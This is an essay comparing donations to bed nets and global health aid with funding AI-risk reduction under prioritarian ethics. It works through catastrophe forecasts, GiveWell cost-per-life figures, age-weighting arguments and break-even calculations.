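AI could also do great damage by disabling the systems that deliver food, water and power. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and other forecasters considered how AI might cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. But an event of that size is far smaller than one that kills hundreds of millions, and there has been little work on who would die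 in a larger event.

Xia's team estimate that if international trade in food had stopped in 2010 and harvests had stayed the same, the world's countries could have fed 94.8 per cent of their people. About 350 million would have gone without. Some of them would have been in wealthy countries that import most of their food, but people with savings can usually find food for longer than people without. The UN Statistics Division estimates that 3.8 billion people have no social protection, such as a pension or unemployment benefit.

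In the first weeks of a blackout, a rich city whose residents rely on pumped water and refrigerated food might well be more dangerous than rural Niger, where a farmer may have neither. After a year without imported fertiliser, vaccines or malaria drugs, the farmer's children would be in great danger too. The longer the collapse lasted, the more likely it would be that the poor died at a higher rate than the rich.

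### Assuming an equal risk for everyone

Shulman and Thornley avoid this question by assuming that everyone is equally likely to die in a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17 per cent risk over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people during that decade, so they multiply 1.85 per cent by 5/9 and conclude that an American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 1.03 per cent.

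This assumption is doubtful for Americans. The United States would be a target in a nuclear war and would lose nearly all its crops in Xia's worst scenario, so the assumption probably understates Americans' risk from such a war. It may overstate their risk from a pandemic.

When the death toll is so high, however, assuming equal risk introduces only a small error into a prioritarian total, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty about γ. Suppose that 5 billion of today's 8.3 billion people die. If everyone's risk is equal, the extremely poor make up 10 per cent of the dead. If all 811 million of them die, they make up 16 per cent, and the weighted loss is 1 per cent lower than under equal risk at γ = 1 and 9 per cent higher at γ = 2. If they all survive, the weighted loss is 2 per cent higher than under equal risk at γ = 1 and 13 per cent lower at γ = 2.

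The assumption is much less safe for smaller disasters. If 830 million people died, a tenth of humanity, anywhere from none to nearly all of them could be extremely poor. At γ = 2, the weighted loss would be about 2.5 times as great if nearly all the victims were extremely poor as it would be if none were. So to value preventing a regional famine, a prioritarian needs to know how poor the victims would be, but she can use the population average for extinction or anything close to it.

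### The probability of an AI catastrophe

The expected number of poor people killed depends on how likely each of these events is, and published estimates often don't distinguish between them. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), people in the AI industry use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability of disaster, but some mean literal extinction and others include lesser outcomes.

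A few researchers have estimated the probability of extinction itself. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two of them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if governments don't regulate AI and developers don't agree to slow down. These are two people's opinions, and reporters have more reason to quote a high number than a low one.

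Larger surveys have tended to ask about extinction together with other outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard with AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, about the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The Harvard audience gave a mean of 50.5 per cent before the event, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. We can't tell how much of the probability was for extinction in either group. If AI systems took permanent control but left everyone alive, the poor might suffer badly but would not be among the dead.

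Shulman and Thornley's figures have the same problem. Ord's 10 per cent estimate for AI is the risk of existential catastrophe. A permanent dictatorship could qualify as one without killing billions, so it is a mistake to treat the whole 10 per cent as a risk of mass death.

Other researchers appear less concerned. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, and *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) reports that existential risk was not what troubled most of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems about how likely they think extinction is, because someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of it may still worry more about a harm she considers certain.

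The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran in May and June 2026, is more useful because it asked specifically about deaths. The event in question was an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
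| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30 per cent if it is slow.

Killing everyone within five years would count as killing more than 10 per cent, so if the experts were consistent, their median estimate for such an extinction can't be higher than the figures in the table. It could be much lower. Some of the forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would kill even 10 per cent of people, because they expected earlier, smaller disasters to prompt governments to act.

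The difference greatly affects the number of expected deaths. At today's population, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths, including 8.1 million among the extremely poor. Each percentage point of risk of a catastrophe that kills exactly a tenth of humanity amounts to 8.3 million, and anywhere from none to nearly all of them could be extremely poor. The 5 per cent estimate for 2050 could therefore mean anywhere from 42 million to 415 million expected deaths.

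### Who will be poor when it happens

Those forecasts run to 2100, and by then most of the 811 million will have died of other causes or stopped being poor. The relevant count is of people who are poor when the catastrophe happens, including many who have not been born yet.

The World Bank expects little progress in the short run. If countries grow as they did in the decade before the pandemic, both the number and the percentage of people in extreme poverty will be higher in 2030 than in 2026. The UN Statistics Division is slightly more optimistic and expects about 9 per cent of people to still be extremely poor in 2030. The Bank also expects that by then 87 per cent of the extremely poor will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in countries affected by conflict or fragile government, or both.

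Longer-term projections of extreme poverty vary widely. Mahler (*Extreme Poverty*, 2026) calculates that if countries stay on their current paths, the global rate will rise from about 10 per cent to about 15 per cent by 2050, an increase of more than 600 million people. One reason is that the population is growing by nearly 2.5 per cent a year in countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, compared with 0.5 per cent elsewhere. The number of poor people could therefore grow even if the poverty rate fell in every country. But if every country reduced poverty as quickly as South Korea once did, the World Bank calculates that the global rate would fall to 1.2 per cent.

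If the rate reached 15 per cent, the extremely poor would account for 12 per cent of the weighted loss from extinction at γ = 1 and 31 per cent at γ = 2. At Korea's pace, those shares would be only 1 and 3 per cent. A prioritarian who expects a catastrophe in the 2030s can use today's figures with little error, but how many of the victims would be poor is much less certain if it happens around 2050.

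All these projections extend economic trends from before AI could do most human work. They are least reliable in the rapid scenario, because AI that could match the best humans at nearly everything would change what people earn. The experts also thought a catastrophe was most likely in that scenario.

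## The poor lives that aid can save

Nobody knows how many poor people an AI catastrophe would kill, or when. Estimates of the lives that aid can save are more reliable, because charities have distributed bed nets, vaccines and medicines for years and researchers have studied the effects. Still, giving a single dollar figure for the cost of saving a life makes these estimates look more precise than they are.

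### The cost of saving a life

GiveWell (2021), last updated in November 2025, estimates that saving a life with the Against Malaria Foundation's bed nets costs about $5,500, $1,000 more than the figure Lifland used in 2022. The table gives GiveWell's estimates for its four top programmes, based on grants from 2022 to 2024. The last column is approximate because it divides one rounded cost by another.

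| Programme | Cost per item | Cost per life saved | Items per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 | $3,500 | 1,800 |
| Malaria medicine | $7 | $4,000 | 600 |
| Cash incentives for infant vaccination | $146 | $4,500 | 30 |
| Bed nets | $6 | $5,500 | 900 |

GiveWell makes a separate estimate for each grant, usually for one programme in one country or region, and then takes a weighted average. In March 2024, for example, it gave $9.9 million for malaria medicine in Borno, Nigeria, at about $3,500 per life saved, and $2.0 million for malaria medicine in Togo, at $6,500 per life saved. Treating a child cost twice as much in Togo. Together the two grants should save about 3,100 lives, at roughly $3,800 per life. GiveWell rounds its averages up to the nearest $500 because it doubts that its models can detect differences of a few hundred dollars.

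The cost covers planning, management and distribution as well as the nets themselves (GiveWell 2017). GiveWell also tries to count what other funders' contributions would otherwise have achieved. It adjusts the effects found in studies, since researchers often study unusually well-run programmes in suitable places. It then makes rough percentage adjustments for effects that are hard to measure, such as drug resistance and herd immunity.

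Many of the inputs are educated guesses, and GiveWell calls estimates that rest on limited information "extremely rough". In 2011 GiveWell found that errors in a standard reference work on disease control had made its deworming estimate wrong by a factor of about 100. GiveWell has since done its own analysis of potential grants, so an error of that size is less likely now, but a donor shouldn't put much weight on the difference between $4,500 and $5,500.

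Saving the next life can also cost more than the average. In an invented example from GiveWell, the first $1 million of nets goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves lives at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria, where saving a life costs $8,000. The average is about $6,700, but anyone who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000 per life saved. GiveWell expects its programmes to become less cost-effective over time, and to do so quickly if its funding grows fast.

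GiveWell's funding is growing fast. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, it raised $616 million in the year to January 2026 and directed $427 million to programmes that it expects to save about 86,000 lives. Dividing the $427 million by the lives saved gives about $5,000, but this is not the cost per life, because the money also paid for things like research and raising incomes, while GiveWell counted only the lives saved by grants with lower mortality as a main aim. It expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026.

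### How many deaths aid could prevent

Those 86,000 lives are a small part of the number aid could save. About 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, including 2.3 million newborns, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026). According to figures cited by GiveWell, 4.33 million of the year's deaths were in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. GiveWell calculates that 87.5 per cent fewer young children would die in poorer countries if their death rate matched that in rich countries. That implies about 3.8 million preventable deaths a year.

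Aid is unlikely to prevent all of them at prices close to today's. Saving 3.8 million children a year at $5,500 each would cost $21 billion, but the cheapest opportunities would run out long before every child was saved. Matching the death rates of rich countries would also take clean water, good roads and hospitals that can care for premature babies. The 3.8 million figure leaves out adults and older children, though, so it isn't a limit on everything aid can do. UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) estimates that another 2.1 million older children, adolescents and young people died in 2024.

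*Financing the transition*, a 2026 paper on disease control, reports that health aid fell by about 21 per cent in 2025, mostly because the United States cut its contribution by 67 per cent, or more than $9 billion. In response, GiveWell made 25 grants worth $53 million, about 0.6 per cent of the American cut.

The Center for Global Development (2025) estimated that lower American aid spending led to between 500,000 and 1 million deaths in 2025. *USAID Cuts May Lead to Deaths of Over 3 Million Children* (Prager, 2026) cites an estimate by Boston University researchers of 780,000 deaths in the first year.

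Forecasts to 2030 are much larger. In 2025, UCLA reported a study projecting more than 14 million additional deaths from cuts to USAID, the American aid agency, including over 4.5 million among children under five. That now looks too high for the American cuts alone, because the study assumed that USAID's programmes would almost disappear. Its coordinator, Davide Rasella, later told Devex that new estimates put the reduction at less than 40 per cent, not the 83 per cent the government had announced.

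A newer study covers all donors. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026) projects 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030 if aid keeps falling at its current pace (uncertainty range 6.2 to 12.6 million). Under much deeper cuts, it projects 22.6 million. ISGlobal, the research team's institute, considers the 9.4 million scenario closest to what is happening.

Nobody has counted these deaths directly. Marco Rubio and Elon Musk have said that no deaths have been linked to the cuts. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) includes interviews with parents from three families who think the loss of services contributed to their children's deaths. Three families' accounts can't establish a total, but the lack of a count is only weak evidence that few people died. The Center for Global Development's *We Don't Know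 the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* notes that representative data from humanitarian crises do not exist. Lee Crawfurd, a researcher at the Center who did not work on the forecasts, told CNN that the precise numbers should be treated with caution but that people will probably "die in large numbers".

### Yearly deaths and a single catastrophe

Extinction would kill 8.3 billion people once, whereas the 3.8 million preventable child deaths recur every year. A yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 2,200 would cause as many expected deaths. The 9.4 million deaths from aid cuts equal the expected deaths from a one-time extinction risk of 0.11 per cent.

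Forecasts of AI risk usually cover longer periods. If 3.8 million children continued to die preventable deaths every year until 2050, the total would be about 91 million, which equals the expected deaths from a 1.1 per cent chance of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for 2050 imply 42 to 415 million expected deaths from an AI catastrophe if AI progresses rapidly, and 8 to 83 million if it progresses slowly, depending on how much of humanity the catastrophe kills.

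So the two problems are roughly similar in size, and it is hard to say which is larger. The 91 million may be too high, because child deaths have more than halved since 2000. But WHO reports that this decline has slowed by over 60 per cent since 2015, and the Gates Foundation projected in *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) that child deaths would rise in 2025 for the first time in a generation.

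These totals give every death the same weight. They also don't measure how much of either problem a donor's money can solve, which affects the comparison per dollar. But a prioritarian first has to account for the difference in age.

### Why the age of the people saved matters

Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly children under five in sub-Saharan Africa, according to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*. The vitamin A programme is for children under five, and the vaccination programme is for infants. Most of the people these programmes save are therefore very young.

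This is less true of aid in general. In the forecast of 9.4 million deaths from aid cuts, only 2.5 million are of children under five. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* cites an estimate that USAID could prevent 3.3 million deaths a year, about half of them from HIV/AIDS, which kills many adults. (It also cites a count for the first months of the cuts in which two-thirds of the dead were children, so the proportion is uncertain.)

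Prioritarians consider a small child's death especially bad. Suppose a poor girl of three has one unit of welfare a year and would otherwise live to 65. The table uses the earlier formula for how bad a death is to compare her death with that of the poor woman of 30.

| γ | Cost of the girl's death | Cost of the woman's death | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 35 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3.08 | 0.773 | 4.0 |
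| 2 | 0.318 | 0.0179 | 18 |

A utilitarian gives the girl's death more weight only because she loses more years, while a prioritarian also does so because she would die with a lifetime total of just three units.

At high values of γ, most of the value of saving the girl comes from the first few years she gains. If she survived malaria at three but died of something else at ten, a utilitarian would count only 11 per cent of the full benefit. A prioritarian would count 39 per cent at γ = 1 and 73 per cent at γ = 2. The value of bed nets then depends less on how long the survivors live, which is useful because nobody knows exactly how long that will be. But at γ = 2, giving the girl seven more years counts 13 times as much as giving the woman her remaining 35, which many people who want to favour the young will find excessive.

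### The fair innings result

The idea that young people have a special claim to be saved is known as "fair innings", after a batsman's turn in cricket. John Harris brought it into debates about health care in 1985. In his version, everyone is entitled to reach some threshold age, and any years beyond it are a bonus. Prioritarians don't need a threshold, because the weight they give to additional years falls gradually as a life gets longer.

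Adler and colleagues illustrate the idea with a case from the philosopher Greg Bognar. A doctor has one dose of a drug that would give either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old ten more healthy years. A utilitarian is indifferent, because the gain is the same. If both patients have one unit of welfare a year and will die now without the drug, a prioritarian counts the gain to the 20-year-old three times as much at γ = 1 and nine times as much at γ = 2.

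They then prove a general result about two people of different ages who have the same income at each age and the same chance of surviving each year of life. The value of reducing the younger person's risk of death, divided by the value of the same reduction for the older person, is always higher for a prioritarian than for a utilitarian. This holds for both the ex ante and ex post forms of prioritarianism, and for any strictly concave priority function. A prioritarian may still favor saving the older person if, for example, income rises so steeply with age that she would gain much more by surviving, but the margin is smaller than it would be for a utilitarian.

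The two forms reach this result for different reasons. An ex post prioritarian considers how little welfare the younger person would have had if she died now. An ex ante prioritarian considers her expected lifetime welfare, which is lower than the older person's because she might die before reaching the older person's age.

The result does not establish how much extra weight the young get. On the ex ante view, the extra weight can be tiny, as it was for the five-year-old girl at low risk, so only the ex post view gives bed nets a large advantage for saving the young.

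### Newborns

The formula gives extreme results for the youngest children. A child who dies at birth has a lifetime total of zero, and when γ is 1 or more, g falls without limit as the total approaches zero, so her death counts as infinitely bad. The table shows how bad an infant's death is for an ex post prioritarian, as a multiple of how bad the poor woman's is.

| Age at death | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
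|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.8 | 5.4 | 55 |
| One month | 1.9 | 8.6 | 670 |
| One day | 1.9 | 13 | 20,000 |
| Birth | 1.9 | infinite | infinite |

This matters in practice because nearly half of the children who die before five are newborns. If the formula at γ = 2 were taken literally, a donor should save one baby on its first day rather than 20,000 adults. The formula also could not settle the comparison with extinction, because some of the dead would be babies born moments earlier, making that loss infinite too. The problem does not arise in Adler and colleagues' model, where everyone has already lived through the first period of life.

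At γ = 1 the effect is limited, because the badness of a death grows slowly as age approaches zero, and few babies are close to age zero at any moment. If deaths were spread evenly over the first year, they would be on average 6.7 times as bad as the woman's death. At γ = 2 the average badness is infinite.

The simplest fix is to keep γ below 1. At γ = 0.5, a death at birth counts 3.1 times as much as the woman's. But a problem that concerns infants seems a poor reason to rule out γ = 1 and γ = 2 for adults.

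One could also adopt ex ante prioritarianism, which weights people by their expected lifetime totals. A newborn with a good chance of survival has a high expected total, so her weight stays moderate, though it becomes infinite again if she is certain to die. Ex ante prioritarianism also faces objections of its own, including Fleurbaey's example of a change that is certain to make things worse.

A better fix is to add a constant to everyone's lifetime welfare before applying g, as one can do for lives barely worth living. The next table shows the effect at γ = 2, again relative to the poor woman's death.

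| Constant added | Death at birth | Death at three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 18 |
| 1 | 58 | 14 |
| 5 | 13 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 3.9 |

Any positive constant removes the infinity, but the choice of constant changes the value of a newborn's life by a factor of more than ten. An exponential function, g(w) = −e^(−βw), also gives finite values at birth and works for negative welfare. It requires a similar choice, because the strength of the priority depends on β and the units of welfare. Neither repair determines how much a newborn's death should count, so we have to choose the number partly by which results we can accept.

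### Whether infants lose less by dying

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that death is worse for a young adult than for a newborn, although the newborn loses more years. In his view, how bad a death is depends on the strength of the victim's interest in continuing to live. That interest depends on how much good the future would contain and how closely the victim is connected to it psychologically, through memories, intentions and character. A newborn has no plans and will not remember this week, so she has only a weak interest in the life she would have had at 40.

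Many people share this judgement, including some parents who would think it worse to lose a child of ten than a baby in its first week. It might also fix the newborn problem. But multiplying an infant's loss by a fixed fraction wouldn't work, because a fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite. The discount would have to reduce the loss to almost nothing at birth, at least as fast as the priority weight rises.

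The view has less effect on the value of saving a three-year-old, who can talk, remembers people and is attached to them. For her death to count no more than the poor woman's, the discount would have to remove 44 per cent of the child's weighted loss at γ = 0, 75 per cent at γ = 1 and 94 per cent at γ = 2. It is hard to believe that her connection to her future is weak enough to justify the larger discounts.

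A prioritarian can also question the principle. Suppose a vaccine works only in infancy and prevents a disease that kills people at 30. An infant has little interest now in living beyond 30, yet the vaccine seems as valuable as a cure at 29. McMahan's defenders can reply that the infant will grow up either way and will then have a strong interest in surviving, whereas a baby who dies never acquires one. That answers the example, but it implies that a loss can be smaller because the person died too early to ever care about it. This is a strange reason to count the loss for less on a view that compares whole lives.

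I think most prioritarians would do best to treat McMahan's view as a reason for caution about newborns.

### Two people who would both die at 30

Bostrom doubts that having lived fewer years strengthens a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic condition, which will kill each of them at 30. One dose of a therapy exists, and whoever gets it will live to 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because the child has lived fewer years. To him, their claims seem equal, or perhaps the 20-year-old's is stronger because he has less time left.

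An ex post prioritarian can agree that the claims are equal. If both have one unit of welfare a year, each will have a lifetime total of 30 without the therapy and 50 with it. The value of treating either of them is g(50) − g(30), which doesn't depend on their present ages. Bostrom prefers to judge how fortunate people are by their total years of life, as the prioritarian formula does when every year is equally good.

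The answer changes if the condition will kill both of them tonight. The 10-year-old would then have a total of 10 and the 20-year-old a total of 20. At γ = 0, treating the 10-year-old counts 1.3 times as much as treating the 20-year-old, because he gains 40 years and the 20-year-old gains 30. It counts 1.8 times as much at γ = 1 and 2.7 times at γ = 2. Prioritarians favour him here because he would die younger.

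Bostrom's argument therefore counts against giving priority to all young people, but not against giving it to children who would die of malaria at three. He also notes that newborns in poor countries have low expected total lifespans because so many die in infancy, while young adults there have already survived those years. So even by his measure, the youngest children in poor countries are among the worse off.

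## Weighted lives saved per dollar

Suppose a donor is choosing whether to spend $1 billion on bed nets or on work to reduce AI risk. The break-even risk reduction is how much the AI work would have to lower the probability of catastrophe to do as much weighted good as the nets. The donor can calculate this without knowing how likely the catastrophe is or what AI safety grants achieve. She needs those facts only to judge whether the grants would lower the probability by that much.

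### The break-even test

break-even reduction = (lives aid saves × weighted loss per life) / weighted loss if everyone dies

At GiveWell's average of $5,500 per life for bed nets, $1 billion saves about 182,000 lives. Extinction would kill 8.3 billion people. If every death counts the same, the weights cancel, and $1 billion of AI work must lower the probability of extinction by 0.0022 percentage points (182,000 / 8.3 billion), or about 1 in 46,000, to match the nets. If the donor counts only the deaths of the 811 million extremely poor, and everyone the nets save is extremely poor, the AI work must lower the probability by 0.022 percentage points, or about 1 in 4,500.

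Both figures depend on how much it costs to save a life through aid. They would be 57 per cent higher at $3,500 a life, GiveWell's estimate for vitamin A supplementation, and 31 per cent lower at $8,000. Someone spending $1 billion at once may well pay more per life than the current average.

### The tenfold limit

Ignoring everyone who isn't extremely poor is the most extreme way to favour the poor, and it raises the bar only tenfold. Suppose that a poor person's death counts r times as much as anyone else's, that p is the poor's share of humanity (0.098), and that the people saved by nets are the same age as the people killed in the catastrophe. Then

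bar = 0.0022 points × r / (p × r + 1 − p)

Raising r makes the nets more valuable, but it also makes extinction worse, because a tenth of the dead would be poor. As r grows, the fraction approaches 1/p, which is about 10. The table uses the poor woman and the better-off man of 30 from the earlier example.

| γ | Her death as a multiple of his | Bar for $1 billion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.0006 |
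| 1 | 0.79 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.0049 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 0.011 |
| Only the poor count | no limit | 0.022 |

The bar can rise to at most ten times its level when all deaths count equally. A utilitarian's bar starts lower because she counts the poor woman's death for less than the man's, so moving from her view to the last row raises the bar about fortyfold. If poverty is defined more widely, so that the favoured group is the 3.7 billion people living on less than $8.30 a day, the limit falls from ten times the equal-deaths level to 2.2 times.

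A prioritarian who gives a lot of extra weight to the poor but none to the young has only a moderately stronger reason to prefer nets than someone who counts every death the same.

### Adding the children's ages

In practice the ages differ, because nets mostly save small children and most of the people extinction would kill are adults. Suppose that everyone aid saves is a poor three-year-old. In the catastrophe, half of the 811 million poor people are aged 8 and half are 30. Of the other 7.49 billion, 27 per cent are aged 8 and the rest are 30. As before, the poor have one unit of welfare a year and would live to 65, and everyone else has three and would live to 80.

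At γ = 1, where the loss is log(lifespan / age at death), the steps are:

1. A three-year-old's death costs log(65/3), or 3.08, so the 182,000 deaths that aid prevents cost about 560,000.
2. A poor victim of the catastrophe loses log(65/8), or 2.09, at age 8 and log(65/30), or 0.77, at age 30. The average is 1.43.
3. Any other victim loses log(80/8), or 2.30, at age 8 and log(80/30), or 0.98, at age 30. With 27 per cent of them aged 8, the average is 1.34.
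4. Extinction therefore costs 811 million × 1.43 plus 7.49 billion × 1.34, or about 11.2 billion.
5. Dividing 560,000 by 11.2 billion gives 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points.

The same steps give the other columns.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per child saved by aid | 62 | 3.08 | 0.318 |
| Average loss per poor victim | 46 | 1.43 | 0.0638 |
| Average loss per other victim | 168 | 1.34 | 0.0152 |
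| Total loss that aid prevents | 11.3 million | 560,000 | 58,000 |
| Total loss from extinction | 1,294 billion | 11.2 billion | 166 million |
| Bar for $1 billion, in points | 0.0009 | 0.005 | 0.035 |

The bar rises fortyfold between γ = 0 and γ = 2, and much of the rise comes from the children's age. If aid saved poor 30-year-olds at the same price, the bar would rise only fourfold, from 0.0005 points to 0.002. The remaining factor of ten arises because prioritarians think it especially bad to die at three. This is also why the bar at γ = 2 can exceed 0.022, the most it could reach when ages were matched.

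The figure of 0.035 for γ = 2 depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. It would be 0.038 if the children killed were nine years old and made up 28 per cent of those who aren't poor. Adding a constant of 20 units to everyone's lifetime welfare, one of the remedies for the extreme weights on newborns, lowers it to 0.007. An ex ante prioritarian who thinks that everyone faces only a small risk gets 0.009. A donor who accepts γ = 2 should therefore treat 0.035 as the high end of a range.

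AI work is at least as cost-effective as bed nets if it saves a life in expectation for at most $13,800 at γ = 0, $2,400 at γ = 1, or $345 at γ = 2. The utilitarian threshold (γ = 0) is higher than the $5,500 it costs to save a life with bed nets because the average victim of extinction would lose more welfare than a poor child does.

### Published estimates of what the money buys

In 2018, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* put the price at a mean of $9,200 per year of life, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. Lewis assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a project costing $1 billion a year that would cut the risk by 1 per cent of itself. Allowing for uncertainty, this came to a fall of about 0.00013 points for each billion, or 330,000 years of life. (Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives only about $3,000. The mean is higher, presumably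 because Lewis used ranges for the inputs and the unlucky combinations are very expensive.)

Using bed nets to save a three-year-old who then lives to 65 costs about $89 per year of life, roughly a hundredth of Lewis's mean figure for reducing extinction risk. Lewis accepted that the best global health work was more cost-effective on this view, but pointed out that reducing extinction risk still compared well with extra health spending in rich countries. He also thought it would be suspicious if the same cause came out best on every theory.

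The 2022 forum estimate of $375 per present life saved through work on AI risk is far more optimistic than Lewis's. It assumes a 10 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe this century, and that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would reduce that risk by a relative 1 per cent. That is 0.1 percentage points for $3 billion, or 0.033 points per billion. The starting risk is ten times Lewis's, and a relative reduction of 1 per cent costs $3 billion instead of $100 billion. No data support the 1 per cent figure in either estimate.

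Funders' standards are close to the optimistic end. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* collects estimates of the minimum an existential risk grant must achieve to be worth making. The median is equivalent to reducing the risk by 0.022 percentage points for $1 billion, or about $560 per life. These estimates reflect what people in the field think a good grant achieves, so they are weak evidence of what grants actually achieve. Existential risk also includes outcomes that kill nobody.

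Shulman and Thornley consider a package of American spending on nuclear war, pandemics and AI that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect it to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, and their best guess is 0.5. If the catastrophe would kill exactly 5 billion people, the package costs between $16,000 and $80,000 per life saved. It easily passes an American cost-benefit test, but it saves fewer weighted lives per dollar than bed nets at all three values of γ.

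The AI part may do much better, though, because it is expected to cost at most $10 billion. If that $10 billion produced a fifth of the 0.5-point fall, each billion would buy 0.01 points. That would be enough at γ = 1 even if the catastrophe left 3.3 billion survivors.

#### Jones on AI spending

The best-known recent work recommends a much larger budget, at a much higher cost per life saved. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what a purely selfish American would pay to avoid dying in an AI catastrophe. His baseline risk is 1 per cent over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Valuing a life at $10 million, he concludes that the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade. Across 10 million simulations with other inputs, the average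 was 8.1 per cent, though in a third of them the best amount was zero. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones now summarises the result as at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

On those baseline assumptions, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about 0.000011 percentage points. Even if we count everyone in the world, that is $1.1 million per life saved, and the spending falls short of the bar by a factor of about 80 at γ = 0 and 3,000 at γ = 2. This is consistent with the spending being worthwhile for someone buying safety for herself, since she can sensibly pay far more than it costs to save a stranger's life with a bed net.

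*The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* explains that Jones's $10 million is what a life is worth to the person paying, while GiveWell's $5,000 is what it costs to save one, so the two figures aren't comparable. A commenter compared them when Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, shared Jones's paper with effective altruists, objecting that GiveWell's charities save lives for about 2,000 times less than $10 million. The poster agreed, and answered that Jones was writing for policymakers. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* also extends Jones's model to people who care about strangers as much as foreign aid budgets imply, which raises a rough minimum for AI safety spending from 1.8 to 4 per cent of GDP. For someone who has already decided to give money away, the extended model reduces to funding whatever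 saves lives most cheaply.

Jones's budget is hard to reconcile with his own inputs. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, and in the baseline it lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. He values a remaining life at roughly 120 times yearly consumption, so the benefit is about 0.4 years of GDP. The model appears to weigh the lives saved against one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts for ten. If all ten years are counted, the baseline budget falls to zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4 per cent. Many experts think the risk is higher than that, so the case for large budgets may survive.

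He may also underestimate how much good the first few billion dollars would do. He assumes a dollar does almost as much good after $100 billion of spending as at the start. Impatient_Longtermist puts worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million, and in such a small field early money probably does much more good than later money.

#### The estimates compared

| Estimate | Fall in risk per $1 billion, in points | Cost per life | Clears the bar at |
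|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | 0.000011 | $1.1 million | none |
| *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* | 0.00013 | $100,000 | none |
| Shulman and Thornley, whole package | 0.00025 to 0.00125 | $16,000 to $80,000 | none |
| Median funding bar | 0.022 | $560 | γ = 0 and 1 |
| 2022 forum estimate | 0.033 | $375 | γ = 0 and 1 |

(The third row assumes 5 billion deaths, so its bar is about 1.7 times higher than for extinction.)

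The largest estimate is 3,000 times the smallest, whereas moving γ from 0 to 2 changes the bar by a factor of 40. Two donors who disagree about AI safety and bed nets therefore more likely disagree about what the money achieves than about how much priority to give the worse off. But γ is decisive for a donor who accepts the optimistic estimates, which clear the bar easily at γ = 1 and narrowly miss it at γ = 2. If later money does a tenth as much good as earlier money, the forum estimate falls to 0.0033 points and clears the bar only at γ = 0.

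### Whether anyone can measure the reduction

All of these figures are estimates. GiveWell can draw on trials in which some villages got bed nets and others did not. AI safety grants can't be tested this way because there is only one world to try them in, and if the catastrophe doesn't happen, nobody will know which grants helped.

Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for figures such as how much $10 million to a given organisation would lower extinction risk. Michael Dickens replied that nobody could produce such a figure with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said rough estimates were possible, but readers would disagree about the inputs, and changing them would radically change the results. Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell and then on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, added that the field changes too fast. One of the studies GiveWell relies on took about eight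 years, and a line of safety research can go out of fashion sooner than that.

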